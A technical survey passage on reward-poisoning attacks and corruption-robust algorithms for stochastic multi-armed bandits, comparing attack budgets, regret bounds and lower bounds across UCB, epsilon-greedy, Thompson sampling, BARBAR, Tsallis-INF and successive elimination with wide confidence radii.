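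An attack is also harder to notice when each arm's altered rewards follow a fixed distribution. *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2024) shows that a statistical test can often detect the attacks of Jun and colleagues and of Liu and Shroff, because an arm's altered rewards no longer look like draws from one distribution.

### How cheap the attack on UCB can get

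An attacker who knows T can force linear regret on UCB with a budget on the order of √log T instead of log T. Jun and colleagues left open whether this is possible without knowing T. It is difficult because UCB's exploration bonus keeps growing with ln t and eventually exceeds any fixed margin the attacker creates between the target arm and the others. A margin wide enough for a trillion rounds uses more of the budget than necessary if the run ends after a thousand.

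Zuo solved this by making the margin depend on the number of pulls. In Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses*, an expanded version of the UCB paper that appeared in its final form in 2024, the margin after the nth pull of an arm is

3σ · eⁿ.

The learner returns to that arm only when 3σ√(ln t / n) exceeds this margin, which requires ln t to be greater than e²ⁿ, so the waits between pulls grow very quickly. By round t, the learner has pulled each non-target arm at most ½ ln ln t times, rounded up. This limit is 2 at a million rounds and stays 2 until t passes about 5 × 10²³.

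At the last of these pulls, eⁿ is at most about e√ln T, so the margin is never much wider than an attacker who knew T would have chosen. The total cost is of order

Kσ√log T + Σᵢ Lᵢ,

up to log log factors, and the guarantee holds for all horizons at once. The same method works against Thompson sampling at a cost that also grows as √log T.

Zuo compared the attacks over a million rounds with two arms and normally distributed rewards. The figures below are total changes to the rewards.

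| Noise σ | Gap | Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on UCB | Zuo's attack on Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 247.3 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 241.7 | 15.9 | 19.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 239.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 475.5 | 31.0 | 26.7 |

With little noise and a gap of 2, the attacker changed rewards by a total of 3.6, and the learner lost nearly two million in reward. The learner pulled the better arm at most twice in every trial. The gap has a large effect on the total change the older attack needs, because the attacker must offset the gap at each of many pulls. Zuo's attack has to offset it at most twice, so most of its total comes from the noise.

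The attacker cannot do much better than this. Zuo proved that, for two arms and a sufficiently long horizon, an attacker who spends less than Δ + 0.22σ√log T − 1 fails: with probability 0.9, UCB pulls the best arm in more than one round out of 26. The proof looks at the last round in which the learner pulls the target. For UCB to choose the target there, the best arm must have the lower index. If the best arm has n pulls by then, the attacker must have lowered its average by the gap plus roughly its bonus. An average over n pulls falls by that amount only if the total reduction is n times as large, or about

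n · (Δ + σ√(log T / n)) = nΔ + σ√(n log T),

leaving out constants. Both terms increase with n, so the cost is lowest when the best arm has a single pull, and even then it is of order Δ + σ√log T. The bound applies to an attacker who knows T as well, and Zuo's attack exceeds it only by log log factors.

### Why ε-greedy costs more

The budget needed to attack ε-greedy cannot be reduced to √log T. Zuo proved that, for two arms with the usual schedule and a sufficiently long horizon, an attacker with a budget of at most cΔ log T / 6 fails with probability at least 0.8, where failure means that the learner pulls the best arm in more than a quarter of all rounds. The attack by Jun and colleagues, which needs a budget of order log T, therefore has the smallest possible order of growth.

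The proof again considers a late round in which the learner deliberately chooses the target. The best arm's average must then be below the target's, even though random exploration has already given the best arm at least ½c ln T pulls. To lower that average by about Δ, the attacker must reduce the total reported reward by about Δ times the number of pulls, whether through one large false report at the start or many small ones. Each later random pull adds a genuine reward to the average, and the attacker has to compensate for it.

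With UCB, an attacker can prevent most exploratory pulls of the best arm. UCB pulls an arm only when that arm's index is the highest, and the index depends on reported rewards that the attacker has already falsified. One very low reported reward therefore lowers the arm's average and delays its next pull. In ε-greedy, reported rewards don't affect the random exploration rounds, so the best arm still gets its share of those rounds however low its average is.

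Randomness alone doesn't protect a learner, though. The first version of Zuo's paper contrasted UCB with randomised algorithms in general and suggested that UCB might be the easiest to exploit. A later result showed that Thompson sampling, which is also randomised, can be attacked with a budget of √log T, the same as UCB. Its probability of choosing an arm depends on the arm's average, so a sufficiently low reported reward makes that probability tiny. Attacking ε-greedy takes a larger budget because its exploration ignores the data.

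More random exploration increases the attack budget needed. The upper bound by Jun and colleagues covers any exploration schedule, and its main term is the sum of the leads multiplied by the number of random pulls per arm. If ε falls only as t^(−1/3), each arm receives on the order of T^(2/3) random pulls for a fixed number of arms, and the attack budget grows at the same rate. But the learner's regret without an attack is then also of order T^(2/3), far worse than logarithmic.

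The ranking of UCB and ε-greedy is based on the best available attack over a long horizon, and it can reverse in a particular experiment. Liu and Shroff's general attack used a smaller budget against ε-greedy than against UCB. With ε = 1/t, ε-greedy explores only a handful of times in 100,000 rounds, and their attack doesn't exploit the fact that UCB can be made to abandon an arm with one very low reported reward.

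### Reports that no real arm could produce

These reductions in the attack budget depend on how large a single change may be. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) notes that the attacks of Jun and colleagues, Liu and Shroff, and Zuo all assume that the attacker can lower a reward without limit. The assumption matters most for budgets of order √log T, which depend on a few extremely low reports. For clicks, σ can be as large as 1/2, so the one-report attack on UCB over a million visitors would have to record a click count below −5 for a single visitor. Even the allowance β(1) in Liu and Shroff's attack is about 1.8 for ten advertisements with δ = 0.05, although the reward for a visitor can only be 0 or 1.

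The fixed reduction and the replacement with random noise are less extreme, since the change per round doesn't have to grow with T. Both can work within a lower limit on rewards if the target's mean is far enough above it and, for a signal such as clicks, if the attacker changes reports at random to produce the right average. Zuo's lower bounds still hold, because restricting the attacker can only make an attack harder. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, attacking UCB requires a budget of order log T rather than √log T, according to the result on limited data verification described earlier.

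## Why does it matter whether the attacker moves before or after the choice of arm?

In every attack described so far, the attacker sees which arm the learner pulled before deciding what reward to report. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced a weaker adversary, who must commit to any changes before the learner draws an arm. They called these changes corruption. A learner that randomizes its choices can keep its regret low under corruption without knowing the budget, which the two-world argument shows is impossible under attack.

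### The two orders of play

| Step | Corruption | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The learner sets a probability for each arm. | The learner pulls an arm. |
| 2 | Every arm generates a true reward. | That arm generates a true reward. |
| 3 | The adversary sees the probabilities and all the rewards, and may change any of the rewards. | The attacker sees the arm and its reward, and may change that reward. |
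| 4 | The learner draws an arm and receives its altered reward. | The learner receives the altered reward. |

The corruption budget C′ limits the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change made to any arm:

C′ = Σₜ maxₖ |Xₖ(t) − X̃ₖ(t)|.

Lowering nine arms by 0.1 each in one round therefore counts as a corruption of 0.1, even if the learner pulls the tenth arm. The attack budget C, by contrast, counts only the change to the arm the learner pulls.

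An adversary that moves before the choice of arm can still prepare a different change for each arm, so moving first restricts it less than one might expect. For example, it can follow the rule "subtract 0.4 if the learner draws the best arm" in either order. Under corruption, where the adversary moves first, this rule uses 0.4 of the budget in every round, but under attack, where it moves second, the rule uses none when the learner draws another arm.

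The appropriate way of counting depends on the source of the false data. If an intruder edits a database, each edited record counts against the budget, as in an attack. Construction work next to a restaurant, an example from Lykouris and colleagues, is closer to corruption because it makes the restaurant less pleasant for a while whether or not the learner recommends it.

If the learner doesn't choose at random, it makes no difference whether the attacker moves before or after the choice of arm. The rewards reported so far fully determine which arm UCB or successive elimination chooses next, so an attacker who knows the algorithm can predict that arm and change only its reward. C′ therefore equals C, and the attacks on UCB work equally well in either order. Lykouris and colleagues point out that corrupting the first O(log T) rounds can make successive elimination discard the best arm, after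 which the algorithm never recovers.

### The same manipulation at two prices

Suppose there are two arms with mean rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, a gap of 0.2, and T = 100,000 rounds. The learner pulls whichever arm has the higher average reward so far with probability 98% and the other with probability 2%. Without an attack, it pulls the inferior arm about 2,000 times and loses about 400 in total reward.

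The attacker lowers the better arm's reported rewards by 0.4, so the arm appears to yield 0.2. The result below ignores chance fluctuations and the first few rounds.

| | Corruption | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds that count towards the budget | 100,000 | about 2,000 |
| Budget needed | C′ = 40,000 | C = about 800 |
| Learner's regret | about 19,600 | about 19,600 |

The learner receives the same reports in both cases, but an attacker who moves before the choice needs 50 times as much corruption, because it must lower the better arm's reward in every round and the learner draws that arm in only one round out of 50. Lowering the reward by less would save some of the budget, but even making the two arms look equal in every round takes a corruption budget of 20,000.

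With a corruption budget of 800, the adversary can lower the better arm's rewards for 2,000 rounds. The learner draws that arm in about 2% of rounds, so it sees about 40 lowered rewards, which average 0.2. It then needs another 40 true rewards to bring the average back to 0.4, level with the other arm, and collecting them takes another 2,000 rounds. The learner therefore mostly chooses the worse arm for about 4,000 rounds and loses about 800 in reward, roughly the amount of the corruption.

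This loss of about C′ does not depend on p, the probability of drawing the better arm. With a small p, the learner takes longer to recover, but less of the corruption reaches its data, and these two effects cancel out. An attacker's changes all reach the data, so the loss is about C/p, up to the most the learner can lose in T rounds.

### Layers with different speeds

The learner in this example explores at a fixed rate, so its regret is linear even without corruption. Lykouris and colleagues also wanted logarithmic regret in that case, so they ran several copies of successive elimination at different speeds.

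If the learner knows C′, it needs only two copies. In each round, it selects the slow copy with probability 1/C′ and otherwise the fast one. The selected copy pulls whichever of its remaining arms it has pulled least, and only that copy records the reward. The slow copy receives at most one unit of corruption on average, and at most ln(1/δ) + 3 with probability at least 1 − δ. Slightly wider confidence intervals can account for this corruption. When the slow copy eliminates an arm, the learner removes it from the fast copy too. If the fast copy has no arms left, the learner pulls one that remains in the slow copy.

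If C′ is unknown, the learner runs about log₂T copies, called layers. It selects layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ) and gives the small remaining probability to the first layer. For 100,000 rounds there are about 17 layers. If C′ is 1,000, layer 10 receives about one unit of corruption, because the learner selects it once in 1,024 rounds on average. The learner doesn't need to identify layer 10 as the first reliable layer, because whenever any layer eliminates an arm, the learner also removes that arm from all the faster layers, the ones it selects more often. The slower layers therefore eventually correct errors in the faster ones.

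This correction takes time. The reliable layer needs about log T / Δ² pulls of an inferior arm to eliminate it, and the learner selects that layer only about once in C′ rounds. Until then, a faster layer that has wrongly eliminated the best arm may keep pulling the inferior one. The inferior arm can therefore add about C′ log T / Δ to the regret, and up to K times as much because the reliable layer also has to test the other arms. The full bound is of order

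K · C′ · Σₖ log²T / Δₖ

when C′ is at least 1. Corruption multiplies the clean regret, which is a severe penalty when the gaps are small and the clean regret is already of order √(KT).

### Giving bad arms another chance

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) presents an algorithm whose regret bound has a separate additive term for corruption. The algorithm is called BARBAR, short for "Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse", because it never eliminates an arm. It divides the run into epochs.

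1. At the start of an epoch, the learner has an estimated gap gᵢ for each arm, initially 1. It plans nᵢ = λ/gᵢ² pulls of arm i, where λ is a large constant times a slowly growing logarithm.
2. The epoch lasts N rounds, where N is the sum of all the planned pulls. In each round, the learner draws arm i with probability nᵢ/N.
3. At the end, the learner divides each arm's total reported reward by nᵢ to estimate its mean.
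4. It subtracts gᵢ/16 from each estimate as an allowance for error and takes the highest result as its estimate of the best mean. An arm's new gap is that figure minus the arm's own estimate, but never less than 2^(−m) after epoch m.

Each epoch's reward estimates use only the reports from that epoch, so old corruption loses its influence.

Suppose the adversary lowers arm i's rewards by a total of C′ during an epoch of N rounds. The learner plans to draw the arm nᵢ times, or in a share nᵢ/N of the rounds, so about C′·nᵢ/N of the corruption enters the arm's observed total reward. Dividing by nᵢ gives an error of about C′/N in the estimated mean. This error does not depend on nᵢ, so corruption cannot distort a rarely drawn arm more than a frequently drawn one.

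The next epoch can be at most about 4K times as long. An inferior arm gets too many pulls only if its gap is not much larger than the error, so each of these pulls loses at most about C′/N. Multiplying this by 4KN rounds gives a loss of order KC′. The error's effect on later epochs shrinks faster than the epochs grow, and the total regret is of order

KC′ + Σₖ log²T / Δₖ.

The constants in the paper's formula for λ are large. With ten arms, a million rounds and a 5% risk of failure, λ is about 10,600. The first epoch then lasts about 106,000 rounds, during which the learner draws all ten arms equally often.

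No learner can avoid a loss of order C′. Gupta and colleagues consider two arms whose rewards are always 0 and 1. In each of the first 2C′ rounds, the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability one half, for an expected total corruption of C′. During these rounds, the observed rewards don't reveal which arm is better, so the learner can only guess and loses about C′ on average.

### Algorithms for both kinds of reward

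Another approach starts from bandits in which an adversary may choose every reward. Algorithms for that problem always randomize their choice of arm and can guarantee regret of order √(KT), but for a long time nobody knew whether the same algorithm could also achieve the best logarithmic rate when the rewards were stochastic. *Tsallis-INF* (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018) showed that one algorithm can do both without being told which kind of rewards it faces, which is known as a "best of both worlds" result.

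Tsallis-INF works with losses, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. After each draw, it estimates the chosen arm's loss as the reported loss divided by the probability of drawing that arm, and sets the other arms' estimates to zero. Dividing by the probability makes each estimate correct on average, because if an arm has a 2% chance of being drawn, its loss is multiplied by 50 when the learner draws it. The learner adds up these estimates and gives lower probabilities to arms with higher totals. In round t, the probability of drawing an arm with gap Δ is roughly 1/(Δ²t).

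The proof that this limits the effect of corruption is short for two arms, leaving out constants and small terms. Let N be the expected number of times the learner draws the inferior arm. The algorithm's general guarantee limits its regret on the altered rewards to about √(N log T). Corruption can change the difference between the two arms' total rewards by at most 2C′, so the same regret is also at least ΔN − 2C′. Therefore

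ΔN ≤ 2C′ + √(N log T).

The left side grows faster with N than the right side, so N cannot be large. Solving for N gives a true regret, ΔN, of order log T / Δ + C′. *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) extended this reasoning to any algorithm with a guarantee of the same form and slightly reduced the logarithmic factors for large C′.

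Zimmert and Seldin state the result for regret on the altered rewards, where corruption adds only about √(C′ · Σₖ log T / Δₖ). This is consistent with the lower bound of order C′, which applies to regret on the true rewards. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, notes that the two definitions of regret can differ by up to 2C′, which brings back a term linear in C′. The original proof assumes a single best arm, although Zimmert and Seldin's simulations suggest that the algorithm doesn't need this.

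Two papers from 2025 seek similar guarantees from algorithms that need less computation per round. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) modifies BARBAR to remove the factor K. In BARBAR, an adversary who hides the best arm for one epoch can make all K arms look equally good, and the next epoch becomes K times as long. The modified algorithm, BARBAT, fixes the epoch lengths in advance and gives any spare rounds to the arm that did best in the previous epoch. Hu and Chen present this as solving a problem that Gupta and colleagues left open. However, *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (Liu, Wang and Fang, 2025) lists an existing algorithm, CBARBAR, with a bound of the same form.

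Liu, Wang and Fang analyse SAMBA, which stores only the current probability of choosing each arm. If an arm other than the most likely one yields a reward, SAMBA raises that arm's probability, and if the most likely arm yields a reward, it lowers the probabilities of the others. Its regret bound has one fewer factor of log T, but the corruption term is divided by the gap. The step size must also stay below a limit that depends on the gap, which the learner usually doesn't know.

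| Algorithm, with C′ unknown | Order of regret on the true rewards |
|---|---|
| Layered elimination | K · C′ · Σₖ log²T / Δₖ |
| BARBAR | KC′ + Σₖ log²T / Δₖ |
| Tsallis-INF | C′ + Σₖ log T / Δₖ |
| BARBAT | C′ + Σₖ log²T / Δₖ, plus a term that does not grow with T |
| SAMBA | C′/Δ + K log T / Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap |

### Why an attack defeats this protection

All these guarantees assume that a change to an arm's reward is independent of whether the learner draws that arm, but an attacker who moves after the draw can make the change depend on which arm was drawn.

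Suppose the learner draws an arm with probability p and estimates its reward by dividing the reported reward by p. If the attacker must move before the draw and lowers the arm's reward by c, the estimate falls by c/p with probability p and is otherwise unaffected, so it falls by c on average. If the attacker can wait until the learner has drawn the arm, the estimate falls by c/p every time the attacker uses c of its budget. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* identifies this magnification by 1/p as the main difficulty in defending randomised algorithms.

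An attacker who moves after the choice of arm can need a much smaller budget than one who commits first. With a gap of 0.2, Tsallis-INF draws the arm that looks worse with probability about 1/4,000 in round 100,000. If an attacker has been hiding the better arm by lowering its reports by 0.4, one more false report then changes the learner's estimated total for that arm by 1,600. Over all 100,000 rounds, the learner draws the hidden arm only about 290 times by the same approximation, so the attacker needs a budget of about 115. An adversary who commits first would need 40,000 for the same reports.

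Ito explains where the proof fails. If rewards do not depend on the draw, the learner's expected reward equals the average of the arms' rewards, weighted by the probability of drawing each arm. After an attack, the reward depends on which arm the learner drew, so this equality may no longer hold.

BARBAR is also more vulnerable when the attacker moves after the choice of arm. If an epoch has N rounds and the learner draws arm i with probability p = nᵢ/N, an attacker who spends C only when the learner draws that arm changes its estimated mean by C/nᵢ instead of C/N, which is 1/p times as much. Layered elimination relies on the random choice of layer to keep most of the corruption away from the slow layers. But once the fastest layers have eliminated the best arm, any pull of that arm must come from a slower layer, so the attacker can save its budget for the rewards that would correct the mistake.

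Wang and colleagues describe randomised strategies as ineffective against attackers for this reason. Their claim is too broad if it includes learners that know the attack budget C. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* describes randomised algorithms that limit how much any one report can move an estimate. Their regret grows only linearly with C when C is known. The learner in the two-arm example could reduce the magnification from 50 to 10 by pulling the worse-looking arm in 10% of rounds, but it would then lose about 2,000 instead of 400 when nobody attacks. A learner that knows C can work out how much of this extra exploration it needs.

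### How far apart the two settings are

Under corruption, the best learners that don't know the budget lose an amount proportional to C′, so their regret becomes linear in T only if C′ is of order T. Under attack, a budget of the same order as the learner's clean regret is enough to make regret linear. For the standard algorithms, that budget is √T or less, up to logarithmic factors.

In the earlier example with ten arms and a million rounds, an attack budget of about 703 forced a loss of at least 249,600. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the same amount of corruption adds about 7,000 to BARBAR's regret and about 700 to Tsallis-INF's.

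The proof for attacks, where the attacker moves after the choice of arm, doesn't carry over to corruption, where the attacker moves before it. This is because hiding the better arm from a randomised learner under corruption requires a budget of 1/4 in every round, or T/4 over T rounds.

A smaller difference remains when the learner knows the budget. Wang and colleagues show that an attack can then add regret of order KC, compared with order C′ for corruption, so the attacker does up to K times as much damage with the same budget.

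### What different papers call the two settings

The terms papers use for an attack don't reliably show whether the attacker moves before or after the learner chooses an arm. He et al. write about "adversarial corruptions", and their adversary sees the learner's choice before acting. Wang et al. call an adversary "weak" if it ignores the learner's behaviour altogether, while *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* uses the same word for one that only has to commit before the current draw. Ito's "oblivious" adversary may even see the learner's current probabilities.

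| Source | Changes fixed before the draw (C′) | Changes made after the draw (C) |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues; Gupta and colleagues | corruption, written C | not studied |
| Wang and colleagues | corruption, medium adversary | attack, strong adversary |
| Ito | oblivious corruption | targeted corruption |
| *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* | weak corruption, written C∞ | strong corruption, written C |

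The definition of the budget is a more reliable guide to when the attacker moves than the name is. If the budget counts the largest change across all arms in each round, a bound such as KC + Σₖ log²T / Δₖ does not apply to an attacker who sees which arm was drawn.

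## What can a learner guarantee when it knows the budget?

A learner that knows the attack budget C can protect itself without randomizing its choices. It can calculate how far an attacker might have moved each arm's average, and drop an arm only if it would still look worse than another under the worst possible attack. Lykouris and colleagues used this idea against corruption, as a first step towards their layered algorithm. Wang and colleagues showed that the method, which they call SE-WR (successive elimination with wide confidence radius), also works against attacks, and they proved a tighter regret bound.

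### Wider confidence intervals

Like ordinary successive elimination, SE-WR keeps a list of remaining arms. It repeats three steps until the rounds run out.

1. Pull every arm on the list once and update the averages. All the arms on the list now have the same number of pulls, N.
2. Calculate the radius w = √(log(2KT/δ) / N) + C/N.
3. Remove every arm whose average is more than 2w below the highest average.

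Here δ is the probability of failure that the learner accepts. The first term of the radius allows for random error, as in the ordinary algorithm. By Hoeffding's inequality, the random errors of all K arms stay within this term for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ.

The second term accounts for the attack. An arm's average is the sum of its reports divided by N. The attacker can change that sum by at most C, so it can move the average by at most C/N. This holds whether the attacker makes one large change or many small ones, and whether it acts before or after the learner chooses an arm. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's average stays within w of its true mean for the whole run.

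The learner therefore never removes the best arm. The best arm's average is at least μ⋆ − w, and no other arm's average is above μ⋆ + w, so the best arm is never more than 2w below the highest average.

The allowance for attack starts out large but shrinks faster than the allowance for chance. Suppose that 100 million visitors see the ten advertisements from the earlier examples, and that the budget is C = √T = 10,000. With δ = K/T, after 100,000 displays of each advertisement, the radius is 0.019 for chance plus 0.1 for the attack. That is far too wide to separate a click rate of 10% from one of 5%, so the learner keeps showing all ten. After ten million displays each, the allowances would be 0.0019 and 0.001.

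### How long an inferior arm survives

To bound the regret, take an inferior arm with gap Δ and ask how many pulls make the radius small enough to remove it. Two conditions together are enough:

- after 64 log(2KT/δ) / Δ² pulls, the allowance for chance is at most Δ/8;
- after 8C/Δ pulls, the allowance for the attack is at most Δ/8.

Once the arm has had as many pulls as these two numbers combined, w is at most Δ/4. The true means differ by Δ, and each average is off by at most w, so the averages differ by at least Δ − 2w, which is at least Δ/2. That is as large as 2w, so the learner has removed the arm by about this point. (The lemma by Wang and colleagues has 6C/Δ in place of 8C/Δ, while its proof uses 8C/Δ. The difference affects only the constant.)

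Each of these pulls loses Δ. Multiplying gives a loss from this arm of at most

64 log(2KT/δ) / Δ + 8C,

and adding up the K − 1 inferior arms gives a total regret of order

Σₖ log T / Δₖ + KC.

Setting δ = K/T makes the logarithm of order log T. Failures then add at most K to the expected regret, because they occur with probability at most K/T and the regret is at most T when they do.

The attack term no longer depends on the gap. When two arms are close, an attacker can keep the worse one on the list for longer, but each pull of it adds less regret, and the two effects cancel.

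For the advertisements, the formula limits each inferior one to about 2.6 million displays and the total loss to about 1.15 million clicks. Showing an inferior advertisement to everyone would lose 5 million. The actual loss is lower than the formula's limit because the constants in the proof are looser than necessary. If we ignore chance fluctuations and the attacker uses the whole budget to erase 10,000 clicks on the best advertisement, the learner removes the other nine after about 822,000 displays each and loses about 370,000 clicks. By a calculation like the earlier one, erasing about 1,400 clicks would be enough to make UCB1 lose nearly 5 million.

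Lykouris and colleagues analysed the same elimination rule but obtained an attack term of Σₖ C/Δₖ, which is much larger when gaps are small. The extra factor of 1/Δ comes from one step in their proof. They allow an inferior arm

(36 log(2KT/δ) + 6C) / Δ²

pulls. The square in the denominator is necessary for the logarithm, because chance errors shrink only as 1/√N. The effect of an attack shrinks as 1/N, so 6C/Δ pulls are enough for that part. Using 6C/Δ² is still correct, since gaps are at most 1, but at a gap of 0.05 it is twenty times too many. In the advertising example, it allows 24 million pulls for the attack instead of 1.2 million.

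Near the end of their paper, they note that C can replace C/Δ in this theorem, but not in their results for the layered algorithms, where the factor C comes from the wait for a rarely selected layer.

The SE-WR bound also holds for realised regret, with probability at least 1 − δ. Over N pulls, an arm's total reward differs from its expected value by at most √(N log(2KT/δ)), which is at most ΔN/8 once N reaches the limit above. An arm with a gap of about 1/√T or less may still earn more than the best arm by chance. The bound covers that case because log T / Δ is then at least √T log T.

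### Why the factor K is unavoidable

An attack term of KC means that, with ten arms, an attacker can cause ten times as much loss as the budget alone suggests. No learner can avoid this, even if it knows the budget and the attacker's exact strategy.

In the k-th of K possible problems, arm k gives a reward of ε and every other arm gives 0, with no noise. Whenever the learner pulls arm k, the attacker reports 0. Each false report uses ε of the budget C, so the attacker can do this for C/ε pulls. Until then, the learner sees only zeros in all K problems, so it cannot tell them apart.

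With K = 10, C = 100 and ε = 0.5, the attacker can hide the rewarding arm for 200 pulls. In the first 1,000 rounds, the learner can pull at most four arms more than 200 times each, since five such arms would need at least 1,005 rounds. It therefore pulls at least six arms 200 times or fewer. If the rewarding arm is one of those six, the learner has seen only zeros. It has also spent at least 800 rounds on arms that give no reward, losing 0.5 each time, so its regret is at least 400.

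In general, Wang and colleagues obtain a regret of at least

⌊C/ε⌋ · (⌊K/2⌋ − 1) · ε,

where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down. This is of order KC, provided that T is larger than KC. As in the upper bound, the size of the gap cancels, because a smaller ε keeps the arm hidden for longer but makes each mistake cheaper.

The formula gives zero for two or three arms, but running the same game for longer gives a positive bound. In the example, after 2,000 rounds at least one arm has been pulled at most 200 times. If that is the paying arm, the learner has spent at least 1,800 rounds on other arms and lost at least 900, which equals (K − 1)C.

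Randomizing its choices does not protect the learner either. In every run of 1,000 rounds, at least half of the arms are pulled at most 200 times, so one particular arm must be in that group in at least half of all runs. If that arm is the one that gives rewards, the attacker wins those runs.

Bogunovic and colleagues first proved this result for linear bandits. In their construction, each arm depends on its own parameter, so pulling one arm reveals nothing about the others and the problem is effectively an ordinary bandit. On such a problem, their algorithm for a known budget has an attack term of order K^(3/2) · C log T, which is above the limit of KC that SE-WR reaches.

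The factor K arises because an attacker uses its budget only when the learner pulls the arm that gives reward. A learner that explores all K arms evenly pulls that arm in one round out of K, so the budget lasts K times as long as it would under corruption.

Even without an attack, regret must grow at least as fast as Σₖ log T / Δₖ, up to constants that depend on the reward distributions. The hidden-arm argument adds a KC term to this lower bound in the worst case. SE-WR's regret bound matches both terms, so no algorithm can have a better general guarantee of this form, apart from constants.

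### Bounds that do not depend on the gaps

When the gaps are tiny, the term log T / Δ exceeds the largest possible loss. For ordinary successive elimination, the remedy was to split the arms at a gap threshold g. Wang and colleagues build a similar split into the algorithm itself. Their variant, SE-WR-Stop, eliminates arms only until each remaining arm has had a certain number of pulls, then divides the rest of the rounds evenly among those arms.

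Leaving out constants, suppose that the learner stops eliminating at

N = log T / g² + C/g

pulls per arm. By then it has removed every arm with a gap of at least g. Those arms have lost at most about log T / g + C each, or K log T / g + KC together. Any arm still on the list loses less than g per round, so the rest of the run adds at most gT. The total is

K log T / g + gT + KC.

Setting g = √(K log T / T) makes the first two terms equal, and the regret is then of order

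√(KT log T) + KC.

This bound is additive because C appears in a separate term. After the learner stops eliminating, its regret may grow by the same small amount in every round. The total is still sublinear because the threshold g falls as the horizon grows.

Elimination can also stop at N = (log T + C) / g², which uses the looser pull count of Lykouris and colleagues. The arms that the learner has removed then lose at most K(log T + C) / g in total, and the others again add at most gT. With g = √(K(log T + C) / T), the regret is of order

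√(KT(log T + C)).

In this multiplicative bound, the budget and the horizon are under the same square root. With this choice of g, the learner stops eliminating arms at N = T/K regardless of the budget C, but it still needs to know C to calculate the radius.

The multiplicative bound grows only as √C, but it multiplies √C by √(KT), which is usually far larger than anything in the additive bound. The table compares the two bounds for ten arms and a million rounds, leaving out constants. Regret cannot exceed one million in this case.

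| Budget C | Additive: √(KT log T) + KC | Multiplicative: √(KT(log T + C)) | Lower bound: √(KT) + KC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11,800 | 11,800 | 3,200 |
| 100 | 12,800 | 33,700 | 4,200 |
| 1,000 | 21,800 | 100,700 | 13,200 |
| 10,000 | 111,800 | 316,400 | 103,200 |
| 100,000 | 1,011,800 | 1,000,100 | 1,003,200 |

Squaring both expressions gives the exact crossing point. For any positive budget, the additive bound is smaller whenever

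KC + 2√(KT log T) < T.

The multiplicative bound is smaller than the additive bound only when KC is close to T, where both are nearly as large as the worst possible loss. It therefore offers no useful improvement to a learner that knows the budget. Wang and colleagues derive it because its slower growth in C helps them build algorithms for an unknown budget.

The lower bound in the last column combines the hidden-arm argument with the usual √(KT) limit. The additive bound exceeds it only by a factor of √log T in the first term, so regret can stay sublinear if KC is small compared with T. With ten arms and a million rounds, that means budgets well below 100,000. By comparison, a budget of about 700 was enough to force linear regret on a learner that had a clean regret of √(KT) but did not know the budget.

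The stopping rule contributes little, because splitting the arms at g in the analysis of plain SE-WR gives the same additive guarantee. In an earlier version of their paper, Wang and colleagues describe the stopping variants as mainly of theoretical interest and expect plain SE-WR to do better in practice, because it can keep removing arms that are only slightly worse than the best.

### When the assumed budget is wrong

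If the true attack is larger than the learner assumed, SE-WR may eliminate the best arm, and it never restores an eliminated arm. The learner will then keep incurring regret until the end of the run, even if the attacker stops.

The elimination rule has some slack. The learner removes an arm only if it trails by more than 2w, which includes an allowance of 2C/N for the attack. But changes to either arm's reports count toward the same budget, so a total attack of A can change the difference between two averages by at most A/N. The best arm therefore stays on the list, and the regret bound still holds, for attacks up to twice the assumed budget.

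Beyond that, the protection can fail quickly. Suppose the learner in the example with 100 million visitors assumes a budget of 10,000. An attacker picks one inferior advertisement and reports a click every time the learner displays it, while erasing every click on the best one. After about 21,800 displays of each advertisement, the averages of these two differ by 1, slightly more than 2w, and the learner removes the best one. The attacker has altered about 22,900 reports. Only 218,000 visitors have seen the site by then. The learner will show inferior advertisements to all the rest and lose close to 5 million clicks in total. An attack of 20,000 could not have removed the best advertisement unless the chance allowance failed, which is unlikely.

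Assuming too large a budget is safer but can add a lot of regret. The learner cannot tell that nobody is attacking, so it keeps inferior arms on the list for as long as the assumed budget requires. The following figures are for the same ten advertisements, with no attack and every average equal to its true mean.

| Assumed budget | Displays of each inferior advertisement | Clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
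| 0 | 60,000 | 27,000 |
| 1,000 | 128,000 | 57,000 |
| 10,000 | 588,000 | 265,000 |
| 100,000 | 4.5 million | 2.0 million |
| 1 million | 10 million (never removed) | 4.5 million |

When the assumed budget C is large, the loss grows almost in proportion to it. At an assumed budget of a million, the allowance for attack is still too wide when the run ends, so the learner has shown all ten advertisements equally often.

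Lykouris and colleagues regard this loss as the main drawback of wider intervals. Under corruption, their algorithm with two copies avoids it, and a learner prepared for a known C′ still has logarithmic regret when the rewards are clean. Under attack, no such solution exists. By the earlier calculation with K arms, a budget of 2R/(K − 1) can force linear regret on a deterministic learner with clean regret R. A deterministic learner that withstands every attack up to C must therefore have clean regret above (K − 1)C/2 on at least one problem. With ten arms and a budget of 10,000, this bound is 45,000.

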